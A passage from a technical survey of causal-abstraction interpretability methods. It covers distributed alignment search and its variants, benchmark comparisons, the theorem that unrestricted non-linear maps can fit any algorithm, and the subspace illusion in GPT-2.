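5. Make the same exchange of $X$ in the high-level model and compare the two outputs.
6. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network's output moves towards the high-level prediction.

Written as a formula, the search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(R)=\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{CE}\Bigl(L_{h\leftarrow h'}(b),\;H_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)\Bigr),\qquad h'=h_b+RR^{\top}(h_s-h_b)$$

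Here $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the layer's activations on the base and source inputs, and $h'$ is the altered state. The matrix $R$ has $k$ perpendicular columns of unit length. Multiplying by $RR^{\top}$ keeps only the part of the difference that lies along those columns. CE is cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the predicted answer a low probability. The search uses it in place of IIA, which counts passes and failures and so provides no useful gradient. If the high-level model has several variables, each gets its own columns and may have its own source input.

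The original version trained a full square rotation. More recent work, such as *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), trains only the $k$ columns. For two dimensions in a layer of 512 neurons, that means training 1,024 numbers instead of 262,144.

### A swap in two dimensions

In the AND network, a one-dimensional subspace is a direction, so the search has one unknown, the angle $\theta$ between that direction and the $h_1$ axis. Suppose the search is for the variable that holds $x_1$. The base input (0,1) gives the hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1,1) gives (0.60, 1.28). With $x_1=1$ from the source and $x_2=1$ from the base, the high-level model predicts "true".

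At 0° the direction is the neuron $h_1$. The swap produces (0.60, 0.94), which sums to 1.54, and the network outputs "false". At 20° the whole difference between the two states lies along the direction, so the swap copies all of it. This produces (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the network outputs "true".

This table gives the margin $h_1+h_2-1.8$ after the swap for that pair and one other. The high-level model predicts "true" for both, so both margins should be positive.

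| Angle | Base (0,1), source (1,1) | Base (1,1), source (1,0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | −0.26 | 0.42 |
| 10° | −0.06 | 0.28 |
| 20° | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 30° | 0.14 | −0.16 |

A search trained only on the first pair would turn past 20°, because the margin keeps growing until 32.5°. Training on the second pair as well limits the rotation. All 16 combinations of base and source give the right output at any angle between about 14° and 23°, so a perfect IIA determines the direction only to within several degrees. The raw neuron at 0° is the wrong answer, but it fails on only one of the 16 combinations, which gives it an IIA of 94%. The score is this high because the right output for many pairs is "false" almost regardless of what is swapped.

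### The first results

The main experiment of 2023 used the pairs task from the first section. Geiger and colleagues trained a network with three hidden layers on it until it was perfect on unseen objects. They then ran DAS with three high-level models. One had a variable for each pair, as in the three-gate circuit. Another had a variable only for the first pair, and the last only stored which object came first. All three solve the task. The best results for the first hidden layer were:

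| Interior variables | DAS | Nearest single-neuron map | Blocks of neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pair relations | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| First pair relation only | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Guessing scores 0.50. Geiger and colleagues got the middle column of scores by rounding the rotation that DAS found to the nearest map that uses each neuron whole.

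The contrast between the rows is more convincing, because it shows that DAS does not find a place for every proposed variable. The identity of the first object stayed at chance. Geiger and colleagues also ran a second search inside the subspace found for the first pair's relation, to test whether it actually stored the separate objects. That search scored about 0.51, so the network seems to compute the relation and discard the objects.

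The contrast between the columns needs more caution. All nine brute-force scores in the paper's table for this task reappear unchanged in its table for a different task and network, so at least one of the two sets is probably a copying error. The nearest single-neuron map also beats the best block by 13 points in the top row, so the block search left out at least one better map. In the setting that reached 1.00, the two variables had 8 dimensions each and together filled the 16-dimensional layer. With two dimensions each, the score was still 0.97.

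In the other task, a fine-tuned BERT judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word. Some of the sentences contained a negation. DAS again reached an IIA of 1.00, with one variable for the negation and another for whether one word entails the other ("taxi" entails "car"). This time the second search broke down the entailment variable, finding a subspace inside it that held the identity of a word and scored up to 0.98. The variable was therefore closer to two stored words than to a computed relation, and later layers presumably compare the words. The perfect IIA had not revealed this, so the second search is worth running whenever a variable is supposed to summarise its inputs.

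### Learning the size of the subspace

DAS leaves the user to choose $k$. In a layer of 1,024 dimensions there are 1,024 possible choices, and each needs its own training run. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) removed the need for these separate runs with Boundless DAS, which learns $k$ along with the rotation.

It does this by making the edge of the subspace soft. Each variable occupies a run of rotated coordinates that ends at a trainable boundary $b$. Near that boundary, coordinate $i$ takes a share

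$$m_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b-i)/\beta}}$$

of its value from the source and the rest from the base. With $\beta=1$, a coordinate two places inside the boundary takes 88% from the source, and one two places outside takes 12%. Because the shares change smoothly with $b$, gradient descent can move the boundary. Training gradually lowers $\beta$, which sharpens the edge, and the final evaluation rounds every share to 0 or 1.

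Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which was large for such work in 2023. Each prompt gave a price range and an amount, and asked for "yes" if the amount fell within the range. Alpaca answered 85% of the prompts correctly. Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms that each solve the task and searched Alpaca for the interior variables of each one. As a baseline, they replaced the learned rotation with a random one.

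| Interior variables | Random rotation | Best IIA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | about 0.50 | 0.90 |
| That, and whether it is below the upper limit | about 0.50 | 0.86 |
| The midpoint of the range | about 0.60 | 0.70 |
| The range as a whole | about 0.60 | 0.72 |

The two algorithms that check limits gained 36 to 40 points over their baselines, while the two rival algorithms gained 10 to 12. Each figure is the best over many layers and positions, which raises all four figures but would not produce this gap. The successful searches needed only 5–10% of the layer's dimensions for each variable. The map for the lower limit also transferred from one price range to another without retraining (0.94 and 0.95). The map for both limits still scored 0.83 when the instruction asked for "True" and "False" instead of "yes" and "no".

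Learned boundaries aren't always narrow. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) tests Boundless DAS on a task where a language model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the variable that holds the correct name, Boundless DAS matched the high-level model better than ordinary DAS with 20 dimensions, but its subspace took up 47% of the available dimensions. For the position of the name, its subspace took up 15%, and it did about as well as ordinary DAS. Someone who wants a compact location may still prefer to fix a small $k$ by hand.

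### Learning where in the input to intervene

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a separate activation vector for each token at each layer. DAS and Boundless DAS work on one place at a time, so the user has to guess the token or try many. In *HyperDAS*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to choose the token.

This second network, a hypernetwork, takes as input a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", and the target model's activations on the base and source prompts. It scores every pairing of a base token with a source token. It also produces the subspace by reflecting a fixed set of perpendicular directions. The reflection depends on the description and keeps the directions perpendicular. For the base prompt "Vienna is in" and the source prompt "I love Paris", the hypernetwork pairs the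 last token of "Vienna" with "Paris", and swapping the country subspace makes the target model answer "France". The user still chooses the layer.

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about cities, Nobel laureates, occupations, physical objects and verbs. A map's overall score is the average of how often a swap changes the attribute it targets and how often it leaves the others unchanged. They compared HyperDAS with a version of DAS that is trained for both goals at once and always intervenes on the last token of the entity's name. On Llama-3-8B, this baseline scored 76.0, while HyperDAS scored 84.7 with a separate hypernetwork for each kind of entity and 80.7 with one for all. HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation per training pass but needed less memory for all 23 attributes together (68 GB against 110 GB).

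It is less clear how much of that gain comes from finding the right place. The version that scored 84.7 was allowed to treat the base and source prompts differently. On three-token city names, it nearly always read the attribute from the last token of the source and wrote it to the second-last token of the base. If a variable has one location, it should be read from and written to the same place. A version that had to treat both prompts alike scored 76.9, hardly better than the fixed token. Most of its shortfall was on verbs, and it did slightly better than the freer version on cities. But its score fell to 54.8 when it used one hypernetwork for all kinds of entity.

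A hypernetwork can also score well on both halves of RAVEL without isolating any variable. If its input includes both the variable's description and the question in the base prompt, it can detect whether they match, select a token where a swap works when they do, and leave everything unchanged when they don't. Sun and colleagues therefore removed the question from the hypernetwork's input. They also penalised pairings that spread one source token over many base tokens, and allowed only one-to-one pairings in the evaluation. On one kind of entity, hypernetworks trained with no penalty, a moderate penalty and an excessive penalty all scored about 94% with blended tokens, but only the one trained with the moderate penalty still performed well when the pairing had to be one-to-one.

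### Comparisons on a common benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has a track for locating causal variables. An entrant submits an alignment map and a location for each variable of a given high-level model, and the benchmark measures IIA on pairs of inputs fixed in advance. One task instead uses a score based on the network's raw outputs. In the addition task, one variable is whether a 1 is carried. The base "17+25" carries a 1 and the source "30+47" does not, so replacing the base's value of that variable with the source's should change the network's answer from 42 to 32.

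Mueller and colleagues compared five ways of choosing what to swap:

- the whole activation vector
- individual neurons
- principal components, the directions along which activations vary most
- the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a large set of rarely active features
- directions learned by DAS

A trained mask selected which neurons, components or features to swap. Each method was tried at every layer and on a few hand-picked tokens. DAS did best, and the features of sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

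This ranking is good evidence that supervision from a high-level model helps find directions that steer the output as predicted. It is weaker evidence that the network itself uses those directions, because DAS trains on nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures. A later section covers spurious subspaces that do well on such tests. HyperDAS was not among the five.

The newest results on this benchmark come from an open competition. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report significant gains on the causal-variable track from low-dimensional and non-linear maps. Only one team entered that track, with two methods, so the results are weak evidence about which approach is best. Non-linear maps also need their own restrictions, as the next section explains.

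Plain DAS is still in use. In 2026, Feucht and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?". They searched for the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer, and located the addition at layer 18. DAS narrowed down where to look, and further swaps identified the algorithm, in which the model first computes an ordinary sum, 6 + 8 = 14, and then converts it to February.

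### What the user still has to choose

The layer is usually the easiest choice to check, because one can run the search at every layer and plot the scores. In the network for the pairs task, the two pair relations scored 1.00 at the first hidden layer, 0.57 at the second and 0.50 at the third. By then the network has combined them, so they can no longer be swapped. Feucht and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama. The starting month scored above 95% just before the feed-forward block of layer 18 and about 80 points lower just after it, where the answer became swappable. If the scores for the inputs drop where the score for the result rises, that is a good sign that the network computes the result from the inputs there. Scores near the baseline at every layer may only mean that a rotation can't isolate the variable.

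A wrong choice of token is easier to overlook. In Alpaca, the search found the limit checks easily at one position after the amount, much less successfully at the next four, and again at the last token of the prompt. Someone who tested only the positions in between would have rejected a correct algorithm. The relevant position can also vary between inputs. In multiple-choice questions, the right answer's token comes later when the question is longer, so the benchmark lets entrants define a location by its role.

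Some places hold only part of a variable. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a network that answers "true" if two conditions both hold or if a third one does. DAS found the answer almost perfectly at the end of the prompt, and also found an earlier place with an IIA of about 0.78. The earlier place tracked only the third condition, so it matched the answer on inputs where the first two did not both hold, because the third alone determines the answer there. A score well above the baseline and well below 1 can therefore mean a perfect match on some inputs and a failure on others. One can check this by looking at which pairs fail.

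Too few dimensions lower the score. On the pairs task with 16 neurons, the score rose from 0.88 with one dimension per variable to 0.97 with two and 1.00 with eight. A user can look for the size at which the score stops rising. Feucht and colleagues tried up to 8 dimensions for months and weekdays and up to 16 for hours and addition, and the largest was usually the best, so the true optimum may lie beyond that range. With too many dimensions, the swap also changes other variables. In the extreme case, it replaces the whole layer and the network gives the source's answer. On the pairs task, that answer matches the prediction for the first pair whenever the second pairs of base and source have the same relation, which is half the time in a balanced sample. Mueller and colleagues saw this on multiple-choice questions, where whole-vector swaps worked at some layers but did poorly on average because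 they gave both variables the same location.

Badly chosen training pairs are the most dangerous mistake because they can raise the score. Suppose the high-level model answers a multiple-choice question by finding the position of the right answer and then looking up its letter. The right answer is D, the fourth option, while the right answer to the source question is the second option. If both questions use the letters A to D, swapping either the position or the letter predicts B, so no search can separate the two variables. If the source labels its options Q, R, S and T, swapping the position predicts B and swapping the letter predicts R. Mueller and colleagues include pairs of this kind to separate the variables. If different variables, or a swap of the whole vector, score almost as well as the proposed map, that suggests the pairs are poorly chosen.

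The score also depends on whether the network answers the inputs correctly. In Alpaca, the algorithm that checks both limits scored 0.88 on questions the model answered correctly and 0.71 on those it got wrong. Both Mueller and colleagues and Li and colleagues keep only inputs the network answers correctly, so that its mistakes don't count against the map, but the result then covers only those inputs.

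Gradient descent can get stuck at a poor solution, so a low score from a single random start is weak evidence against a high-level model. Geiger et al. and Wu et al. each ran three random starts and reported the best result.

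## Why an unrestricted mapping fits any algorithm, and which restrictions help

Distributed alignment search only rotates a layer's activations before swapping values between inputs. A rotation can fail to find a variable, as it did for the identity of the first object in the pairs task, so finding one is some evidence that the network uses it. The definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible recoding, however, and some recodings match the network to an algorithm it does not use.

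### A recoding that does part of the computation

The first section described a circuit in which $D_1$ records whether the first pair matches but affects nothing, while $D_2$ computes the final answer from all four inputs. Geiger and colleagues call this circuit $M^*$ and the three-gate circuit $M$. Recoding $(D_1,D_2)$ as $(D_1,\mathrm{XNOR}(D_1,D_2))$ turns $M^*$ into $M$. A swap between two inputs shows how the idle variable $D_1$ comes to affect the answer. Both inputs below have the answer "no", but $M$ predicts "yes" if the base input takes the first pair's relation from the source.

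| State of $M^*$ | $(D_1,D_2)$ | Recoded | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base (1,1,0,1) | (1,0) | (1,0) | no |
| Source (1,0,1,1) | (0,0) | (0,1) | no |
| Base after swapping $D_1$ itself | (0,0) | (0,1) | no |
| Base after swapping the first recoded coordinate | (0,1) | (0,0) | yes |

Swapping $D_1$ itself changes nothing, since no later step uses it. Swapping the recoded coordinate gives the predicted "yes", because translating back requires computing which $D_2$ fits the new pair of coordinates, and that computation is the last gate of $M$. The circuit $M^*$ never combines the two relations in a separate step, so the recoding does it instead.

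Setting $B_1$ is just as indirect, because it requires both fixing $D_1$ and giving $D_2$ a new rule. If $B_2$ is already fixed, $D_2$ must be set to a constant instead. The changes that count as setting $B_1$ therefore depend on what else the experimenter has changed.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a suitable recoding exists for almost any network and any algorithm that solves the same task. Their alignment map is a separate invertible function for each layer. Every high-level variable gets its own recoded coordinate, and interventions may only insert values that some run of the network produces, including runs that already contain interventions. They make five assumptions:

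- The inputs are countable, which means that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This holds for text and for digital images.
- No layer merges two inputs, so different inputs always lead to different activations. Some networks violate this, since ReLU discards negative numbers. Sutter and colleagues prove that a randomly initialised transformer satisfies it with probability 1, if one ignores the rounding of numbers in a computer.
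- Every answer is reachable from every layer. For each answer, some state of the layer makes the network rank that answer strictly first. A language model with a large vocabulary may have tokens that it can never rank first, but this seems to be rare in practice.
- The network is big enough. It has a neuron for each high-level variable, in an order that respects which variables depend on which, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
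- The network solves the task on every input.

None of these shows how the network solves the task. The algorithm has to produce the same outputs as the network on ordinary runs, but its internal steps can be anything.

### How the proof works

The proof amounts to giving each input a serial number. Take the pairs task, which has 16 binary inputs, and one hidden layer of any network that solves it. The layer gives each input a different state, so the state identifies the input. The recoding sends the state for input 5 to the code (5,5,5), the state for input 12 to (12,12,12), and so on. The first coordinate belongs to $B_1$, the second to $B_2$, and the third is spare. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so a readout for $B_1$ can map the number to whether that input's first pair matches.

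Swapping $B_1$ from input 12 into a run on input 5 changes the code to (12,5,5). No input produces this code, so the recoding has not yet matched it to a state of the layer, and the proof can assign it one. If the three-gate circuit predicts "yes" for this swap, the proof assigns a state from which the network answers "yes". Only 16 of the 16³ = 4,096 codes come from ordinary runs. The other 4,080 must each get a different state to keep the recoding invertible. There are always enough states, because a small enough change to a "yes" state gives another "yes" state.

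The full proof does this layer by layer, using the spare coordinate to carry information about earlier variables forward. Countability guarantees that a single real number can serve as the serial number and that unused states remain. The recoding cannot help in runs without interventions, so the proof handles those by assuming that the network solves the task.

Fitting an algorithm that stores the first object, or something even less natural, requires just a different table of predictions. The network only needs to have a different state for each input and be able to give each answer, because the recoding contains everything specific to the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

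The safeguards from the section on scores don't remove the problem. Comparing interior variables, as causal abstraction error does, doesn't help because the readouts are correct. Exchanging several variables at once doesn't help either, since the theorem already covers that case. The map can even pass a faithfulness test. Suppose the tester takes the run on input 5 and overwrites the spare coordinate with its value for input 12. The resulting code, (5,5,12), is also the code for swapping both variables from input 5 into a run on input 12, and the recoding already ties that code to a state with the right answer. Random noise in the spare coordinate would produce codes outside the table and might expose the map, but in principle someone could extend the table to those codes too.

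### An older argument about trivial implementation

Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 raised a version of this problem when they attacked the idea that a physical system implements a computation whenever some mapping takes the system's states to the computation's states. Under that definition, a rock runs a program that passes through states A, B and A, because we can label the rock's first state A, its second B and its third A.

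David Chalmers replied in 1996 that implementation requires each component of a computational state to correspond to its own part of the physical system. The causal relations between the parts also have to match those between the components, including in situations that never arise. The rock doesn't meet these requirements because labeling its actual history doesn't show what it would have done from a different state.

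The recoded network passes both of Chalmers's tests. Each high-level variable has its own coordinate, and every permitted swap leads to the predicted result. It passes because the recoding creates the parts before the tests are applied. Chalmers's reply still works if a part must be a physical component chosen in advance, such as a neuron. But then a trained network that spreads its variables over many neurons would not implement its own algorithm either. Geiger and colleagues treat the theorem as a stronger triviality argument and think it probably applies to every causal account of implementation that philosophers had previously proposed.

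### What trained maps achieve

An existence proof does not show whether gradient descent can find such maps. Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map. The simplest used raw neurons, which a greedy search picked one by one. The next used orthogonal matrices, which are rotations with possible reflections. The most flexible used reversible residual networks (RevNets). A RevNet splits a vector into two halves, adds a learned function of one half to the other, and then does the same with the halves swapped. Subtraction undoes each step, so the map is invertible however complicated the learned functions are. Adding layers or width makes the map more powerful.

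On the pairs task, rotations again did much worse in the third hidden layer than in the first. With a 10-layer RevNet as the mapping, the IIA was close to perfect in all three layers. The previous section treated such a drop as a sign of where the network combines the two relations, and that sign is lost when the mapping is a RevNet.

The flexible maps also worked on untrained networks. At the first hidden layer of a randomly initialised network, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80%, where guessing gives 50%. Simpler maps gradually caught up during training. The result for untrained networks goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. The flexible maps probably succeed there because the score covers only runs with a swap. Swaps mostly produce codes that ordinary runs don't, and the map can send those codes to whichever states give the right answer,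 so the network's own answers hardly affect the score.

The experiments on language models used indirect object identification. For example, the correct continuation of "Anna and Ben found a book, and Ben gave it to" is "Anna". The high-level model has one interior variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and it outputs the second name for ABAB and the first for ABBA. Sutter and colleagues tried to find this variable in the middle layer of Pythia models, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. The models ranged from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest sizes (160 and 410 million) learn the task.

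With the non-linear map, the IIA was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The two smallest models, which never learn the task, scored lower after full training. Sutter and colleagues suggest that small models crowd their activations into a few directions late in training, which makes the information harder for the map to extract. Since training a random network can lower its score, the score clearly does not measure how well the network implements the algorithm.

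For the largest model, they varied both the map and the training stage. This model begins to solve the task only at around step 3,000.

| Map | IIA over the course of training |
| --- | --- |
| Rotation | follows the model's own accuracy and comes close to perfect only at the end |
| RevNet with 1 or 2 layers | becomes perfect as training advances |
| RevNet with 4 layers | near perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
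| RevNet with 8 layers | near perfect at every stage, including before training |

These scores come from sentences not used in training, so the maps did more than memorise the training data. But they did not generalise far, because the test IIA was low when Sutter and colleagues trained and tested the map on different sets of names. A variable that records the order of two names should not depend on which names they are, so the map had evidently learned something about the particular names.

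### The maps that could not be learned

Geiger and colleagues report that Sutter's team found it "strikingly difficult" to identify the required interventions, and that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. This would be wrong as a description of the experiments above, where the reversible networks learned most of the maps very well. Geiger and colleagues don't say which experiment they mean, but the best match is the pairs task with the algorithm that stores the first object's identity.

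For that algorithm, the IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues checked whether the RevNet could fit its training data. It got above 99% on 1,000 training samples but never above 55% on 1,280,000. They conclude that the RevNet was probably too small to represent the complicated function in the proof.

The hidden states still contained information about the individual objects. Among 1,280,000 inputs, no two gave the same hidden state, and ten repetitions with different random seeds found no collisions either. But the network had pushed some states very close together. In the third hidden layer, the closest states from inputs with the same two pair relations were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest from inputs with different relations were about 0.015 apart, some 45 times as far. For the raw inputs, the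 ratio was only about two. A map therefore needs much more precision to recover the objects than to recover the relations.

This failure is good news for anyone who wants to use non-linear maps. The trained network does not seem to use the first object's identity after the first layer, and a RevNet of limited size failed to map the network onto the algorithm that does. But this protection is fragile, because it disappeared with a small training set, and earlier in training the same algorithm partially matched the network, especially in the third layer.

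### Which maps to allow

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A search restricted to linear maps may miss variables that the network stores non-linearly, but lifting the restriction lets the search gain accuracy by using more complex maps. There is no accepted principle for deciding how much complexity is too much. The classes of map below are ordered from strict to permissive.

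#### Separate groups of neurons

The strictest class allows no recoding, so it assumes that each variable has its own neurons. Some evidence supports this in places, as researchers have found single neurons that carry a readable quantity, and unusually large activations often line up with individual neurons. The restriction completely blocks the serial-number construction because the network alone determines what happens after a swap, however complicated the readout is.

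It also excludes the distributed variables that rotations were meant to find. In the pairs task, rounding the learned rotation to whole neurons cut the IIA sharply. This matters for causal abstraction error because Méloux and colleagues list separate groups as one of the protections against gerrymandered maps. Separate groups of raw neurons do protect against these maps, but they also reject many correct explanations. Correct explanations can pass if the groups consist of recoded coordinates, but so can the construction in the proof, which gives every variable a separate coordinate, so the protection then has to come from limits on the recoding.

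#### Rotations

Allowing rotations assumes that variables lie in subspaces at right angles to each other. This assumption is one version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store information along directions in their activation space.

Restricting the mapping to rotations, or to linear maps in general, rules out the trick that turned $M^*$ into $M$. Suppose $D_1$ and $D_2$ are two neurons and the answer is "yes" when $D_2$ is above one half. In the table at the start of this section, $D_2$ is 0 for both inputs, and $M$ predicts "yes" whichever of them is the base. Under a linear map, a swap changes the base's neuron values by a fixed linear function of the difference between source and base, so exchanging source and base reverses the change in $D_2$. $D_2$ therefore can't rise above one half in both swaps, and at least one of the predictions fails.

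Restricting the mapping to linear maps protects less in a deep network than in this two-neuron example, because the layers after the swap are non-linear and a linear map can exploit them. Sutter and colleagues found rotations whose IIA exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the rotations had learned some of the task. Rotations can also produce parasite features, which the next section covers.

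Rotations may miss some true structure, but it is unclear how much. Researchers have used linear maps to locate variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and several other tasks. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly, but they point out that this research assumes linearity and so would rarely find a counterexample. Some apparent counterexamples are compatible with linear maps. A language model trained on the game Othello seemed to store the board non-linearly, but Neel Nanda and colleagues found a linear representation when they looked for "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white. Sutter and colleagues also count it against linearity that days of the week lie on a circle in some models. However, a circle fits in a plane, and a method that uses rotations can swap the whole plane.

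Some networks store variables that a linear map can't isolate. In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues found "onion" representations in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of an activation encodes the symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the symbol's position. Suppose the three positions have sizes 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A then gives 1.01 along the direction for A and 0.10 along the direction for B. Changing the last symbol to B should give 1.00 and 0.11. Swapping the third symbol therefore means replacing the last digit of both numbers and leaving the other digits alone, which no linear map can do. A search restricted to rotations would lead to the wrong conclusion that these networks don't store the third symbol as a separate variable.

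#### Invertible linear maps

A network with more features than dimensions can't keep them all at right angles, and general linear maps don't require it to. Suppose a layer stores $x_1$ along the direction (1, 0) and $x_2$ along (0.6, 0.8). A rotation can read $x_1$ without interference from $x_2$ by using the direction (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to the one for $x_2$. But a rotation has to write along the same direction it reads from, so raising $x_1$ by 1 also lowers $x_2$ by 0.6. An invertible linear map can read along one direction and write along another, so it can change $x_1$ alone.

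Under a rotation, a swap never moves the state further than the distance between the base and source states, but a general linear map has no such limit. In two dimensions, one can build a map under which a difference of 0.01 along the first axis makes the swap move the state 10 units along the second. A search could therefore find a map that turns an irrelevant difference between inputs into a large effect on the output. Someone who needs non-perpendicular directions could limit how far the map may stretch a vector, which would keep most of the benefit. Sutter and colleagues' experiments don't test general linear maps, because all the maps they call linear are orthogonal.

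#### Limited non-linear maps

Using a small RevNet assumes that a short computation is enough to separate the variables. Such a map could in principle recover the onion's digits, and non-linear maps did well in the 2025 competition described in the previous section. The map's depth, width and amount of training data determine what it excludes. In the experiments on the largest Pythia model, a RevNet with eight layers excluded nothing, while one with one or two layers still gave a lower score early in training than later.

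The same question came up for probes, and Sutter and colleagues say that researchers never settled it. Some tested whether a probe could also learn arbitrary labels, some plotted accuracy against complexity, and others penalised the length of the probe's description. A comparable check for alignment maps is to train the same class of map on a randomly initialised copy of the network. If it scores nearly as well there, the original score is no evidence about what the network learned in training. This check takes little enough compute to run every time. However, a low score on the random copy does not prove that the map is good, since a trained network may have more structure to exploit.

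### Restricting the maps or asking more of an explanation

One response to the theorem is to restrict the definition, so that a network implements an algorithm only if a map from an approved class relates the two. Sutter and colleagues lean toward this response without endorsing a single class. They advise linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, and some trade-off between accuracy and complexity otherwise. In their results, the rotation's score followed the language model's accuracy much more closely than the RevNet's score did, which they take as intuitive support for linear representations. They admit they can't turn this intuition into an argument. A researcher who assumes linear maps also can't use the results to show that representations are linear, because that would be circular.

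Geiger and colleagues prefer to keep the definition permissive. They argue from a view of causal explanation in which explaining a system means being able to control it and to say what would happen if things were different. Even a contrived map does well by that standard, because it gives the full control described in the first section and lets one change a variable without disturbing the others. They compare the theorem to older results showing that any successful agent must contain some model of its environment. They suggest that we learn something useful about the agent from such results, even though the results don't limit how strange the mapping to its internals may be.

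However, the kind of control matters. In the serial-number construction, each swap works because someone has already computed the algorithm's answer and chosen a state that produces it. Overwriting the output would achieve the same thing, so it is hard to see what the map adds to a separate written copy of the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues don't claim that such a map explains much. They say people rarely want to understand a system only on a fixed set of inputs at one moment, and usually want to know what it will do on untried inputs, how more training will change it, and how it handles a task with vague boundaries. If someone solved the pairs task with shapes and faces in the way the three-gate circuit describes, they should also be able to solve it with up and down arrows, as long as they can tell the two apart. The circuit supports this prediction only if new objects enter it in the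 same way as the old ones. A table of serial numbers has no entry for an arrow, so it gives no prediction for one. The failure on unfamiliar names in the Pythia experiment is a real example of this weakness.

The disagreement over what implementation means matters less for an automated search. A search can't use the permissive definition as its objective, because every algorithm that solves the task would get a perfect score, so it has to restrict the maps in any case. A restriction alone doesn't make the result a good explanation, so the remaining candidates still have to predict something new. A later section covers evidence that linear abstractions can do this.

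Rotations seem the best place to start. They can find distributed variables, they can't amplify small differences, and most existing results use them. A more flexible map makes sense when rotations fail at every layer of a network that solves the task, or when there is independent evidence of an onion-like representation. Its score should appear next to the score of the same map on an untrained copy of the network.

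## Mappings that pass the test but misdescribe the network

A rotation can't amplify small differences, but it can combine two unrelated directions in a layer. The resulting variable sometimes passes interchange interventions even though the network doesn't use it.

### The subspace illusion

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ from its input to its output through three hidden units:

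$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=0,\qquad h_3=x,\qquad y=2h_2+h_3$$

The signal passes through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ also holds $x$ but has no effect on the output, so its direction is causally disconnected. The unit $h_2$ is dormant, meaning it stays at 0 on every input but would affect the output if changed.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, copying $h_3$ from the source gives the state (1,0,5) and the output 5, as expected. Swapping along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$ gives the same output. The two hidden states differ by (4,0,4), and the component of this difference along that direction is (2,2,0), so the patched state is (3,2,1) and the output is again 5. The same happens for any two inputs, so this direction gets a perfect IIA without changing $h_3$. The disconnected unit $h_1$ carries the information about the source, and the patch writes it into the dormant unit $h_2$,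 which affects the output.

Transformers have plenty of room for such combinations in their feed-forward blocks, which expand the activations into many hidden units, then compress them. In GPT-2 Small, each block compresses 3,072 hidden units to 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the hidden dimensions have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Anna and Ben in the previous section. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the feed-forward block of layer 8 plays no significant part. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find two directions for the position, one inside that block and one just after it in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They then removed the part of each direction that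 doesn't affect later computation and repeated the swap.

| What the swap replaces | Drop in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole feed-forward block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
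| Same direction without its ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A drop of 100% means the network no longer prefers either name on average. For the residual stream, "ignored" means ignored by the three attention heads that select the name.

The direction in the block loses most of its effect when its ignored part is removed, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. Replacing the whole block slightly strengthens the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the block's weights with random matrices and found a direction with an even stronger effect. The search can therefore succeed there even if the block has learned nothing about names.

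They found the same pattern with facts in GPT2-XL, where a swap along one direction could change the model's completion of "The Eiffel Tower is in" from "Paris" to "Rome". They also showed that such swaps are closely related to a popular method that edits facts by making a small change to one block's weights. This may explain why these edits work even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored.

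### The dispute over ignored directions

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* rejects the word "illusion". Natural activations vary in many directions, including some that the next layer ignores, and the direction of a genuine variable need not avoid all of these. A test that penalises any reliance on ignored directions could therefore reject good explanations.

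As an example, the reply applies the test to $h_3$ in the copying network. The direction (0,0,1) is the sum of (0,−0.4,0.8), which doesn't affect the output, and (0,0.4,0.2), which does. Swapping with the second part alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the obviously correct direction keeps only 20% of its effect.

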